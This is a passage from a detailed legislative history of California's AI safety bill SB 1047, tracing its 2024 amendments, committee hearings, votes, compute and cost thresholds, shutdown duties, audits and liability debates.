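Wiener also renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The March text required that a developer *shall* determine whether it could make the finding, and the April text changed *shall* to *may*. This was the clearest answer to the catch-22 objection, because a developer that expected to fail could now skip the determination and go straight to the precautions, which hardly changed.

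Some of the other fixes were weaker than they looked. Wiener said he had deleted the clause on joint liability because existing law already provided for it. California law lets a victim collect all economic losses, such as damaged property, from any one defendant, and divides only losses like pain and suffering according to fault, so the company in Umberg's example could still have owed the full cost of a wrecked power station.

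Developers would have had to comply from January 2025 but might have had to wait another 18 months for the state's guidance on which models the bill covered.

Employees gained the most from the revision. The bill already barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. The April text also required developers to let employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer would have to update the employee monthly on its response and share complaints at least quarterly with directors and officers who had no conflict of interest.

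### The Governmental Organization hearing

The second committee spent about 20 minutes on the bill on April 23, according to the hearing list in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) shows that too few members were present at the start for a vote. Bill Dodd, the Democratic chair, left partway through to present his own bill, and Wilk, also vice-chair of this committee, ran the hearing until Dodd returned.

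Wiener said that in 2022 an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents. This was a poor example for his bill because the researchers had used a small drug-discovery model, far below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody had made the toxins it predicted. If anything, the case supported the coalition's argument that small models can be dangerous.

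Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke mainly about CalCompute. She said a British official had traced more than 90 AI partnerships and investments back to six technology companies. She also compared a public cluster to the state's investment in stem cell research. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said young people would live longest with the consequences of what the legislature decided.

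Ben Golombek, filling in for a colleague at the Chamber of Commerce, gave much the same testimony as Daylami had three weeks earlier. He objected to the term "positive safety determinations", which Wiener had replaced a week before. He added that most of the members the Chamber had heard from were small businesses. Wiener had already mentioned Imbue, a startup that supported the bill even though, he said, the rules would apply to it.

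The only senator to ask a question was Bob Archuleta, a Democrat, who wanted to know whether the bill would make developers take security seriously enough. Wiener said that some companies already hired outsiders to try to break their models' safeguards, and that he wanted all of them to do it. He said he did not expect perfection, because no one can reduce a risk to zero.

Wilk then explained why he was changing his position. He said he had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because much of the subject was over his head, but he had since been reading about AI. He added that the federal government was not acting and that he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation". Dodd also recommended a yes vote. When enough members had arrived, the committee passed the bill 11 to 0 without asking for changes and sent it to the Appropriations Committee.

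## Senate passage and the June 5 amendments

The Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1, after about four minutes of discussion. Startups and open-source developers raised concerns, and on June 5 Wiener amended the bill to address them. He limited it to models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, set how much fine-tuning would end the original developer's responsibility, and narrowed the duty to shut a model down.

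### Senate Appropriations

The bill went to the Senate Appropriations Committee in late April because two of its proposals would cost the state money. One was the Frontier Model Division. Wiener intended the Division to fund itself by charging developers fees, up to the reasonable cost of running it. But the largest known models were still below the bill's threshold, so the Division might at first have had no one to charge. It also could not spend the fees until the legislature appropriated them.

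CalCompute, the public computing cluster, could have cost far more. A leading AI chip sold for roughly $30,000 in 2024, so 1,000 of them would have cost about $30 million, before buildings, power and staff. However, this part of the bill would take effect only if a later budget act funded it, so passing SB 1047 would not commit the state to the spending.

On May 6 all seven members of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted to put the bill on the suspense file, where costly bills wait for a single later hearing. That hearing, on May 16, covered 341 Senate bills, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024). The committee held back SB 970, another AI bill, but voted 5 to 0 to pass SB 1047 with amendments.

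Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all five ayes came from Democrats. They included Josh Becker and Aisha Wahab, who had AI bills of their own that year. The two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote on SB 1047, but they voted for two other AI bills the same day. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) shows that the committee voted 7 to 0 for both SB 892, on risk standards for AI that the state buys, and SB 893, which would create a state AI research hub.

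### The texts of April 30 and May 16

Wiener amended the bill on April 30, and the committee amended it again on May 16. Together, these two rounds took three tasks away from the Frontier Model Division:

- running confidential forums where developers could share safety practices
- advising the legislature on AI bills
- monitoring safety risks and the market for AI models

Each of these tasks would have taken staff time, so the committee probably wanted the cuts to save money, although Wiener may have proposed some of them. The bill still required the Division to review its guidance at least every two years in light of new technology, but without the monitoring task, the Division would have had less information for those reviews.

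The drafters also finished replacing the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption". The April 16 version of the bill had made the change almost everywhere and deleted the old term's definition, but one clause still required developers to test a trained model to see whether they could make a "positive safety determination". By May 16 that clause used the new term too.

The April 16 amendments had renamed the determination and made it optional before training. The new name was more accurate, since the determination's legal effect was to release the developer from most of the bill's duties. Wiener did not change the test for the determination until June 5.

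### The Senate floor vote

SB 1047 needed 21 votes on the Senate floor and got 32. One senator voted no and seven were absent or abstained, according to LegiScan. The Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans that May, so at least seven Republicans either supported the bill or did not vote. The floor discussion lasted four minutes, according to CalMatters, a fifth of the time the Governmental Organization Committee had spent on the bill in April.

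The reasons for the wide margin are uncertain, but party loyalty was probably the main one. Wiener was a Democrat who chaired the budget committee, and his party held four-fifths of the seats. The bill had also attracted little attention outside the trade groups that testified against it. By Wiener's account, people said very little about it for its first three months, and by then it had cleared both policy committees.

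Senators also had reason to expect further amendments. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated the day before the vote, Wiener asked critics for suggestions, promised a town hall meeting, and noted that more than three months remained to amend the bill. A senator with doubts could let the bill go forward and decide at the concurrence vote.

When the Senate voted again on August 29, after a summer of public argument, the ayes had fallen only from 32 to 30, while the noes had risen from one to nine. The lack of attention in May therefore seems to explain the small number of no votes that month better than it explains the large number of yes votes.

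### The reaction in May and June

The trade groups had focused on the burden of the bill's duties and the case for federal rules. The startups and open-source developers who joined the debate that spring were more worried about which models the bill would cover and what would happen to models they gave away. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the bill had caused "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception".

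Wiener also had to consider a possible veto by Governor Newsom. In a late May speech, Newsom warned against overregulating AI, according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Newsom had not taken a public position on SB 1047, but some observers already doubted that it would become law.

The Assembly assigned the bill to two committees on June 3. Wiener amended it two days later, before either had heard it. He said the bill was still a "work in progress".

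### The $100 million condition

The text the Senate passed set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also covered smaller models likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024. It still did not contain the $100 million limit that Wiener had described to senators.

According to MultiState, critics complained that many models might soon pass 10²⁶ operations and that the performance clause might gradually cover smaller models as training methods improved. A startup could have stayed well below the threshold and still had to determine whether its model performed well enough to be covered.

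The June 5 version of the bill had no performance clause. Its new definition of a covered model required more than 10²⁶ operations of training, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Developers would calculate that cost from the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the time of training. The state would adjust the $100 million threshold for inflation each year from 2026.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, using computing power that cost $80 million at market prices. The text the Senate passed would have covered the model because its training exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The June 5 text would not have covered it, because the computing power cost less than the new $100 million threshold. The developer would no longer have had to write a safety protocol, test the model for hazardous capabilities or report safety incidents to the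 state.

This could not have happened at 2024 prices. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training the model would take about 139 million chip-hours. Renting such a chip typically cost $2 an hour or more in 2024, so the total would be about $280 million or more. The price would have to fall below about 72 cents an hour for the bill not to cover the model, and to about 58 cents for the total to match the $80 million in the example.

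Once computing became that cheap, the cost condition would determine which models the bill covered. In the example, 10²⁶ operations cost $40 million, so the bill would cover only models trained with more than 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the price fell to $10 million, the effective threshold would be 10²⁷, ten times the number in the bill. The June amendments fixed that number, but the effective threshold would still rise as prices fell.

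The bill valued computing power at "average market prices", so a developer could not avoid coverage by training a model for less. If it trained a model on its own chips for $80 million, but renting the same computing power would have cost $120 million, the bill still covered the model. However, the bill did not specify which prices to average, and cloud companies charge much less for a long contract than for chips rented by the hour. Two careful developers could have disagreed about whether the bill covered a model whose cost was near the threshold.

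Wiener said the change put "sensible guardrails" on rich developers while leaving startups free to innovate. According to MultiState, however, supporters of regulation argued that limiting the bill to the largest and best-financed models weakened its purpose and would shorten its useful life. The Assembly committee's staff similarly said that if 10²⁶-operation models came to cost less than $100 million and proved able to cause critical harm, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

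Removing the performance clause made this weakness worse. With better algorithms, a later developer could use far fewer operations to build a model as capable, and therefore as dangerous, as a 10²⁶-operation model of 2024. The Senate's text would have covered that new model, but the June 5 text would not.

But the clause would have been hard to apply, because it did not name the benchmarks that counted. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that it is difficult to write a rule that reaches only models capable of massive harm. Wiener chose a rule that developers could apply more easily, even though it would miss some dangerous models.

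### When a modified model becomes someone else's

The Senate's text required the original developer to take precautions against harm from derivative models, but set no limit on how much someone else could change a model before it stopped being a derivative. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model". If Meta released a model and another company spent twice as much retraining it as Meta had spent training it, Meta would still have duties concerning the result.

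On June 5 Wiener added a second exclusion, under which a model no longer counted as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, about two and a half times the estimated total for training GPT-4. Developers that allowed others to fine-tune their models also had to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the threshold. That would probably have meant disclosing how much computation the original took, which OpenAI, for one, had not done for GPT-4.

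The amendment left the status of a heavily fine-tuned model unclear. It was no longer a derivative, but the text did not automatically make it a new covered model. If the operations used for the original training counted toward the threshold, the company that did the fine-tuning would take on a developer's duties. If only that company's 5 × 10²⁵ operations counted, the new model would fall below the threshold and nobody would have duties for it. MultiState thought the amendment was meant to transfer responsibility, which is the more sensible reading, but a court would have had to read that into the text.

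A larger problem was that very little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. The Assembly committee's staff cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion word fragments. OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 fragments. A quarter of GPT-4's reported total would be 3.25 trillion fragments, about 16 million times as many. The staff were discussing the fixed limit that replaced the 25% rule later in June, but their objection applies equally to the 25% rule.

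The amendment helped an open-source developer only when another company spent heavily to rebuild the developer's model. If someone spent a few hundred dollars removing the model's refusals, the original developer was still required to have taken reasonable precautions. Open-source developers worried mainly about cheap changes like this.

There is a good argument for leaving that responsibility in place, because a developer that publishes its weights knows that people will try to remove the safeguards and can try to do so itself before release. The bill already required it to have outside experts modify the model in search of hazardous capabilities. The argument is weaker when someone adds dangerous knowledge that the original never had, such as unpublished research on a pathogen, because testing the original would not reveal what the modified version could do. Even then, the developer could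 argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change.

### The first narrowing of the shutdown duty

Supporters of open-source models feared that only developers of closed models could comply with the shutdown duty, because the Senate's text still covered copies in the possession of "a person", who was not identified further.

The bill's June 5 text replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models that people had obtained under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This meant a standard license that anyone could accept, like those for most open-source software.

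If a hospital downloaded an open model under such a license and ran it on its own machines, the developer would not possess that copy and would have no duty to be able to shut it down. If the hospital ran the model on a rented cluster instead, the cluster's operator would arguably possess the copy. Without the license exclusion, Amazon or Microsoft might therefore have needed a way to shut down every copy of an open model that its customers were running.

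The exclusion did not cover models licensed through individual negotiations. If OpenAI negotiated such a license with a cloud company, the copies on that company's cluster would still be subject to shutdown.

The wording still left it unclear whether a license was "discretionary" if the developer made people apply for a download and reserved the right to refuse them, as some do. Later that month the Assembly committee replaced the whole definition with a shorter one, based on which copies the developer controls. Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

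This settled the narrow complaint, but it showed that the bill gave nobody a duty to be able to stop copies already in circulation if a published model turned out to be dangerous. Harm could be prevented effectively only before release, so the developer's judgment about whether to publish mattered more than its ability to shut the model down.

That judgment still worried open-source supporters, because developers could not release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and publishing a model's weights makes that risk harder to control. A few weeks after the amendments, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", as Fortune (2024) reported.

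### The standard of proof and the penalties

Wiener made several less prominent changes on June 5, most of them favorable to developers:

| Subject | Text the Senate passed | Text of June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the limited duty exemption | The developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The developer can "provide reasonable assurance" that there is none |
| Crimes a model commits on its own | Conduct that would break the criminal law if a human did it, with $500 million in damage | The same, but only if a human would need the "necessary mental state" and the conduct injures someone or involves theft or harm to property |
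| Basis for fines | The cost of developing the model, excluding labor | The market cost of the computing power used to train it |
| Incidents involving derivatives | No separate rule | The developer reports those affecting copies it has or controls |
| Cluster customers' internet addresses | The operator obtains them from prospective customers | The operator keeps a record of the addresses customers use |

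The new standard for the exemption addressed the complaint that nobody can prove a model harmless. No set of tests can rule out every dangerous use, so under the old standard a cautious lawyer might have told a developer never to claim the exemption. Wiener added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". He did not say how much certainty was enough, so developers faced the same difficulty the Judiciary Committee's staff had noticed in other clauses that relied on the word "reasonable".

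Wiener also introduced a definition that was circular if read literally. A hazardous capability now meant one that made a harm much easier to cause than it would be without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", but a model qualified for the exemption only if it had no hazardous capability. He may have wanted to avoid counting against a new model any help that an exempted model could already give.

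The new basis would usually have made fines smaller. If a company spent $150 million on computing power and another $50 million on data and other non-labor costs, the maximum fine for a first violation would have fallen from $20 million to $15 million. Fines would also have been easier to calculate, since a court would not have had to decide which of the company's expenses were for the model.

Wiener had refused in April to delay the safety tests. His June 5 amendments kept them on schedule but delayed most of the penalties. Under the amended bill, courts could not award damages to victims for violations before July 1, 2025. For violations before 2026, they could not impose fines or order a developer to delete a model, and could order a full shutdown only if the model was an imminent threat to public safety.

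This gave developers a year to learn the rules without risking a fine. But the Frontier Model Division still had until July 1, 2026, to publish guidance on which models the bill covered, so fines could have begun six months before the guidance appeared.

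## The Assembly Privacy Committee's rewrite, June 2024

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed SB 1047 on June 18, 2024, 8 to 0, with three members not voting. In return, Wiener accepted the largest rewrite of the bill so far. The committee removed the exemption for models that a developer had found safe, required outside audits from 2028, and created a board to oversee the proposed Frontier Model Division. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. The new text appeared on June 20.

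Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney wrote the staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). They began by quoting a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees said AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Sharp and Tosney plainly supported the bill and called its risk assessments the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. They objected to its drafting, and many of their amendments dealt with clauses that a developer could misread or exploit.

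Nineteen groups now opposed the bill outright, up from the nine opponents Senate staff listed in April. They included associations of land title companies and road barrier suppliers, which were unlikely to train a covered model. Most of the 39 supporters were still AI safety groups, startups and investors, but the state council of the Service Employees International Union had joined them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if Wiener made further changes.

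### The end of the limited duty exemption

The June 5 text exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if the developer itself certified, with reasonable assurance, that its model had no hazardous capability. Sharp and Tosney gave two reasons for abolishing this "limited duty exemption". One was the California Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 objection, which Senate staff had rejected in April. Wiener had since made the early determination optional, but Sharp and Tosney still found it confusing to have developers assess a model that did not exist yet.

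The committee's other reason for removing the exemption was that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This is less persuasive, because size is only a rough guide to danger and the exemption let a developer show that its own model was harmless. A company that trained an enormous model to forecast the weather could probably have qualified for the exemption, but under the committee's text it would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

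The Chamber therefore got rid of the clause it had attacked, but the bill became stricter as a result.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also loosened a restriction on developers, a change the staff did not discuss. The June 5 text required developers to refrain from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee's June 20 text required only "other reasonable measures" to keep models from posing such a risk. Developers still needed a safety and security protocol before training, and the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the finished model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but the bill no longer had a separate rule against starting training.

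### From hazardous capabilities to critical harms

The June 5 text defined a critical harm by referring to the definition of "hazardous capability", which meant the ability to enable one of the harms on a list. The committee dropped "hazardous capability" as a defined term and had developers ask how likely a model was to cause or enable a critical harm. One reference to "hazardous capabilities" remained, undefined, in a clause on testing.

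The old definition counted a harm only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Sharp and Tosney thought this excluded too many harms. They wrote that the bill might not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had meant the test to exclude harms from information that people could find elsewhere, so the committee excluded only harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

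The staff admitted that the new wording was imperfect. It gave AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address the possibility that the public information had come from another advanced model.

The new test was also weak on information that was public but hard to assemble. The steps for making a nerve agent might be scattered across dozens of published papers that only a trained chemist could put together. A model that assembled them for a beginner would have met the old test, because it would make the weapon much easier to build. Under the new test, the developer could argue that all the information was already public.

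### Developers and copies

The June 5 text before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a developer as anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model. It excluded several categories, including any "computing cluster". Sharp and Tosney asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. A court would probably have ruled that OpenAI was still a developer, but the text was ambiguous.

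Under the new definition, a developer was whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, or did enough fine-tuning to create a new one. This left a different gap because ownership no longer mattered, so a company that bought a finished model from a bankrupt lab would not have been its developer.

The staff also found a loophole for copies. A "derivative model" included an unmodified copy, and most of the bill's duties did not apply to derivatives. The staff read this to mean that a developer could train a model, copy it to other machines and claim the copies were exempt. The committee made developers responsible for covered models and "covered model derivatives". The new term included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified too little to create a new covered model.

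### The shutdown dispute

Open-source developers had objected that they could not switch off copies other people had downloaded. Wiener's June 5 exclusion for standard licenses was meant to address this, but the Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the exclusion was hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

The committee replaced the definition of a full shutdown, which now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because even an exact copy counted as a derivative, a developer did not have to be able to stop a copy on someone else's computer. The staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model instead of into the model itself.

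This answered the open-source developers' complaint, but the text did not define "controlled". If a cloud company licensed a model from OpenAI and ran it on the cloud company's own machines, each company could have claimed that the other controlled the copy.

### The ban on release and the audits

The June 5 text required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a covered model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm. Sharp and Tosney noted that Merriam-Webster defines "refrain" as keeping oneself from doing something, especially from following a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably asked developers only to try their best. This was a strained reading, since a company that releases a model has not kept itself from releasing it. The committee changed the wording to "shall not", which removed the doubt but probably made little practical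 difference.

The committee also created a new catch-22, at least if the bill was read literally. Developers had to assess whether a covered model could cause a critical harm before "using" it, but they have to run a model to test it. A court would presumably have allowed the testing.

Mandatory audits were a larger change. The June 5 text let developers decide when an outside audit was appropriate, and required the Division to set up an optional system for accrediting auditors. Under the rewrite, from January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. Senate staff had suggested mandatory audits in April, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for them.

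Wiener told the committee that developers would not need the government's permission to release a model. That was true, but from 2028 they would have needed approval from a private auditor accredited by the state.

### The board and the computing thresholds

The committee gave the Frontier Model Division new powers to accredit auditors and change the computing thresholds. The Division would help decide which companies the law covered and how strictly auditors enforced it. The committee also created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, starting in 2026.

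The governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one. The staff hoped this mix would keep the Division fair. It also let the governor choose most of the people supervising the Division, including one from the industry it regulated. Wiener dropped the Division in August, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, but kept the board.

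From 2027 the Division would issue yearly regulations setting the number of operations that made a model a covered model, with separate thresholds for newly trained and fine-tuned models. If it missed the first deadline, the numbers in the bill would stay in force. Sharp and Tosney could imagine the training threshold falling if better data and designs made a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous. They could also imagine it rising if models trained with 10²⁶ operations proved harmless and reviewing all of them would overwhelm the Division once much larger models existed.

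But the Division could not change the $100 million cost condition, so it had much less power to lower the training threshold than to raise it. At 2024 prices of about $2 an hour for a leading chip running at 40% of its peak speed, $100 million bought about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the Division had lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost too little for the bill to cover it. Once the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ would have had no effect.

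### The fine-tuning threshold

Under a rule Wiener had added about two weeks earlier, a model stopped being a derivative after fine-tuning with 25% of the original computing power. The committee replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold, so anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations created a new covered model and became its developer. This settled who was responsible for a heavily retrained model, which the 25% rule had left unclear.

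The old and new thresholds were the same for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. For one trained with 10²⁷, the threshold fell from 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to 3 × 10²⁵, or 3% of the compute used to train the original. The fixed number therefore helped the developers of the largest models, because responsibility would pass to whoever fine-tuned them after less fine-tuning.

The new rule also made one of Wiener's assurances less accurate. He told the committee that the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, but the cost condition did not apply to fine-tuning. A company that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune someone else's covered model, at a cost of about $42 million in 2024 prices, would have had all the duties of a developer.

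Sharp and Tosney themselves had doubts about the threshold. They noted that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) can begin to change a model's behavior, whereas GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, according to a leaked figure.

The bill's threshold was in operations, so these figures have to be converted. If training GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 1.5 × 10¹² per token. Fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would then take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 13 minutes on one leading chip. The threshold was 100 million times higher, and also higher than the estimated total for training GPT-4.

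The example shows that someone could change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning needed to become its developer. It does not show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous, since learning to answer in a different tone or to format an invoice also changes a model's behavior. The staff cited no evidence of how much fine-tuning it would take to teach a model to help build a weapon.

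They proposed letting the Division adjust the number as it learned more. But a much lower threshold would have caused a different problem, because the amount of computation does not show whether someone is training a model on refunds or on pathogens. At 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, a business that fine-tuned a covered model to answer customers' questions could have become a developer, which would have required it to write a safety protocol and pay an auditor.

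### Other changes in the June 20 text

The committee made many smaller changes, most of which the staff described only as updates to the bill's language. Some of them mattered:

| Subject | Text of June 5 | Text of June 20 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and industry guidance | Developers implement all "covered guidance" | Developers consider guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable bodies | Looser |
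| Tests of modified models | Outside experts modify the model to bring out dangerous abilities | The protocol explains how the tests assess the risks of modification | Looser |
| Margin for safety | Tests must show that the model will not come close to a hazardous capability | No stated margin | Looser |
| Safety incidents | Developers report any event on a list | Developers report a listed event only if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Looser |
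| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million in damage | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Tighter |
| Crimes a model commits on its own | Any crime that injures someone or involves theft or harm to property, with $500 million in damage | Only serious or violent felonies, but mass casualties count as well as $500 million in damage | Mixed |
| Yearly certificate | An executive certifies compliance | The executive also describes how he or she checked it | Tighter |
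| Repeat customers of computing clusters | The operator checks them once a year | The operator checks them before each use large enough to train a covered model | Tighter |

The amended rule on crimes could have excluded some very costly ones. Most fraud is not a serious or violent felony under California law, so a $600 million fraud committed by a model might have counted only under the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms".

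Overall, the committee loosened the rules on training and tightened those on release. Developers could start training more easily and with a less demanding protocol. But they could no longer avoid the later duties by determining that their own models were safe, and from 2028 they would need an auditor's certificate. The shutdown amendment helped open-source developers, but they still could not publish a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk.

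### The hearing

SB 1047 was fourth on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2024), but the committee heard it first because Wiener arrived before the other bills' authors. He accepted the amendments at the start, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice said the big companies were fighting a bill that resembled their own voluntary commitments. The other supporting witness was Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, who had founded a startup that made donation software for nonprofits. Kagan argued that relying on promises would punish responsible companies, because they would fall behind less careful competitors.

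The first opposing witness, unnamed in the transcript, was a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. The scientist acknowledged that the bill would not cover the company's current model, but feared that regulating large models would hurt the small companies that built on them. The scientist also said that an arsonist might use a forecast to choose a dry day to start a fire, and that the company would be liable.

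That fear was largely misplaced, because the bill was about disasters on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the committee had just excluded harms from publicly accessible information. The witness's point about cost was stronger, because the company might one day spend $100 million training a forecasting model, and the committee had removed the exemption that such a model could have used.

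Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce said she was still reviewing the amendments. She welcomed the simpler structure but thought it did little to address her main concerns, such as developers' liability for other people's misuse. She also objected that developers might have to shut down harmless products built on a model along with dangerous ones.

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked how long the safety tests would take. Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, estimated that they would take less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million, or under 10% of the cost of a $100 million training run. His estimate is the best evidence the committee heard on cost, but it was for 2024 models and did not include audits, legal advice or the extra work if a test found something dangerous.

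Irwin liked the idea of the Division but had learned from her work on cybersecurity that the state struggled to hire technical experts, so she suggested giving the Division fewer tasks. Wiener said the state would have to pay competitive salaries and that he expected further changes to the Division.

**Liability.** Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked Wiener why he had chosen this approach. Wiener said he had taken a "light touch". He had rejected calls to require licenses, to let victims sue under the bill, and to impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it acted reasonably. He said only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done the safety evaluation.

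This made the bill sound narrower than it was, because the Attorney General could still seek a fine from a developer that skipped its tests, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

Wiener also said the liability in his bill was much narrower than the liability developers already faced under ordinary injury law. Joe Patterson, the Republican vice-chair, asked whether the bill would stop lawsuits under that law, and Wiener said it would not. Developers would therefore face the Attorney General's lawsuits in addition to any from victims.

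The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, could not understand why companies opposed the bill when the EU AI Act would, in her view, demand much more. She said everyone expected the act to require licenses for the riskiest models, though the act contained no such requirement. Daylami had not had time to compare the two laws, but had heard that California's went further in some ways. One of those had been the duty not to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which the committee was removing that week.

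Patterson objected mainly to the rush. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did. He did not think Wiener's goal was "crazy", and he doubted that Congress would act, but he wanted to hear from more of the people affected by such a big rewrite. Bauer-Kahan apologized for the short notice and said her staff had worked late into the night. She would not call the bill a light touch herself, but she thought it was reasonable.

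### The vote and Wiener's commitments

The committee had 11 members, so the bill needed six ayes. It had only five when Wiener left, and Bauer-Kahan kept the roll open for absent members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) gives the final vote:

- **Aye:** Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Jacqui Irwin, Josh Lowenthal, Liz Ortega, Christopher Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson
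- **Not voting:** Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover

All eight members who voted aye were Democrats, and the three who did not vote were Republicans. Those three voted against a gift certificate bill that day, so they were willing to oppose a Democratic bill outright. Patterson had told Wiener that he was not saying he would oppose SB 1047.

Wiener had agreed to keep working with the committee on several subjects:

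- how the state would enforce the bill, together with the Assembly Judiciary Committee
- stronger protection for whistleblowers, also with the Judiciary Committee
- moving CalCompute from the Department of Technology to California's university system
- the structure and responsibilities of the Board of Frontier Models
- a narrow exemption for harms from information that a model provides
- terminology closer to the industry's own, without changing the bill's overall effect

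The bill went next to the Judiciary Committee, which would take up the dispute over liability. Bauer-Kahan also sat on that committee and told Daylami they would probably have the same conversation again there.

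## The Assembly Judiciary Committee, July 2024

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed SB 1047 on July 2, 2024, by 9 votes to 1. The no vote was the first against the bill in any committee. The hearing was mostly about whether developers should be liable for what other people do with their models. Wiener again accepted amendments, and the new text appeared on July 3. It gave whistleblowers much stronger protection but seems to have left the Attorney General's main powers unchanged.

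### What the committee had to settle

In June the Privacy Committee rewrote developers' duties and left most of the enforcement rules to the Judiciary Committee, which handles bills about lawsuits. According to the Privacy Committee's staff summary, only the Attorney General could sue, the 10% and 30% limits on fines remained, and courts could still award damages or order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat.

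The staff still described the fines as a share of development cost, which was probably out of date, since Wiener had changed the basis for the fines to the cost of computing power on June 5.

Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, skipped the tests in its safety protocol and released the model in 2026. Even if nothing went wrong, the Attorney General could have sued for a fine of up to $20 million. But a judge could not have ordered the company to withdraw the model unless there was an imminent threat, which would have been hard to prove without the test results.

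The Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that AI's rapid progress brought "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges", according to California Insider, and warned that highly trained models can behave unpredictably.

### Liability for other people's misuse

According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Laura Bennett, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, said the bill made developers guarantee that they could prevent certain harms, whatever other people did with their models. She compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could use it to build a dangerous car, then holding the designer liable for any crash even if the engine had no defect.

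Wiener replied that the bill required a developer to look for very large risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but did not require a guarantee or impose strict liability. He added that car and plane manufacturers also have to design their engines with safety in mind, even though a driver or pilot may misuse them.

Wiener was right about the text, which prohibited releasing a model only if it posed an "unreasonable" risk. Bennett's comparison was more useful as a warning about how a court might apply that word. An engine maker usually knows what kind of vehicle its engine is for, but a model's developer may have thousands of customers with different purposes. After a disaster, a judge might overestimate how easily the developer could have foreseen a misuse.

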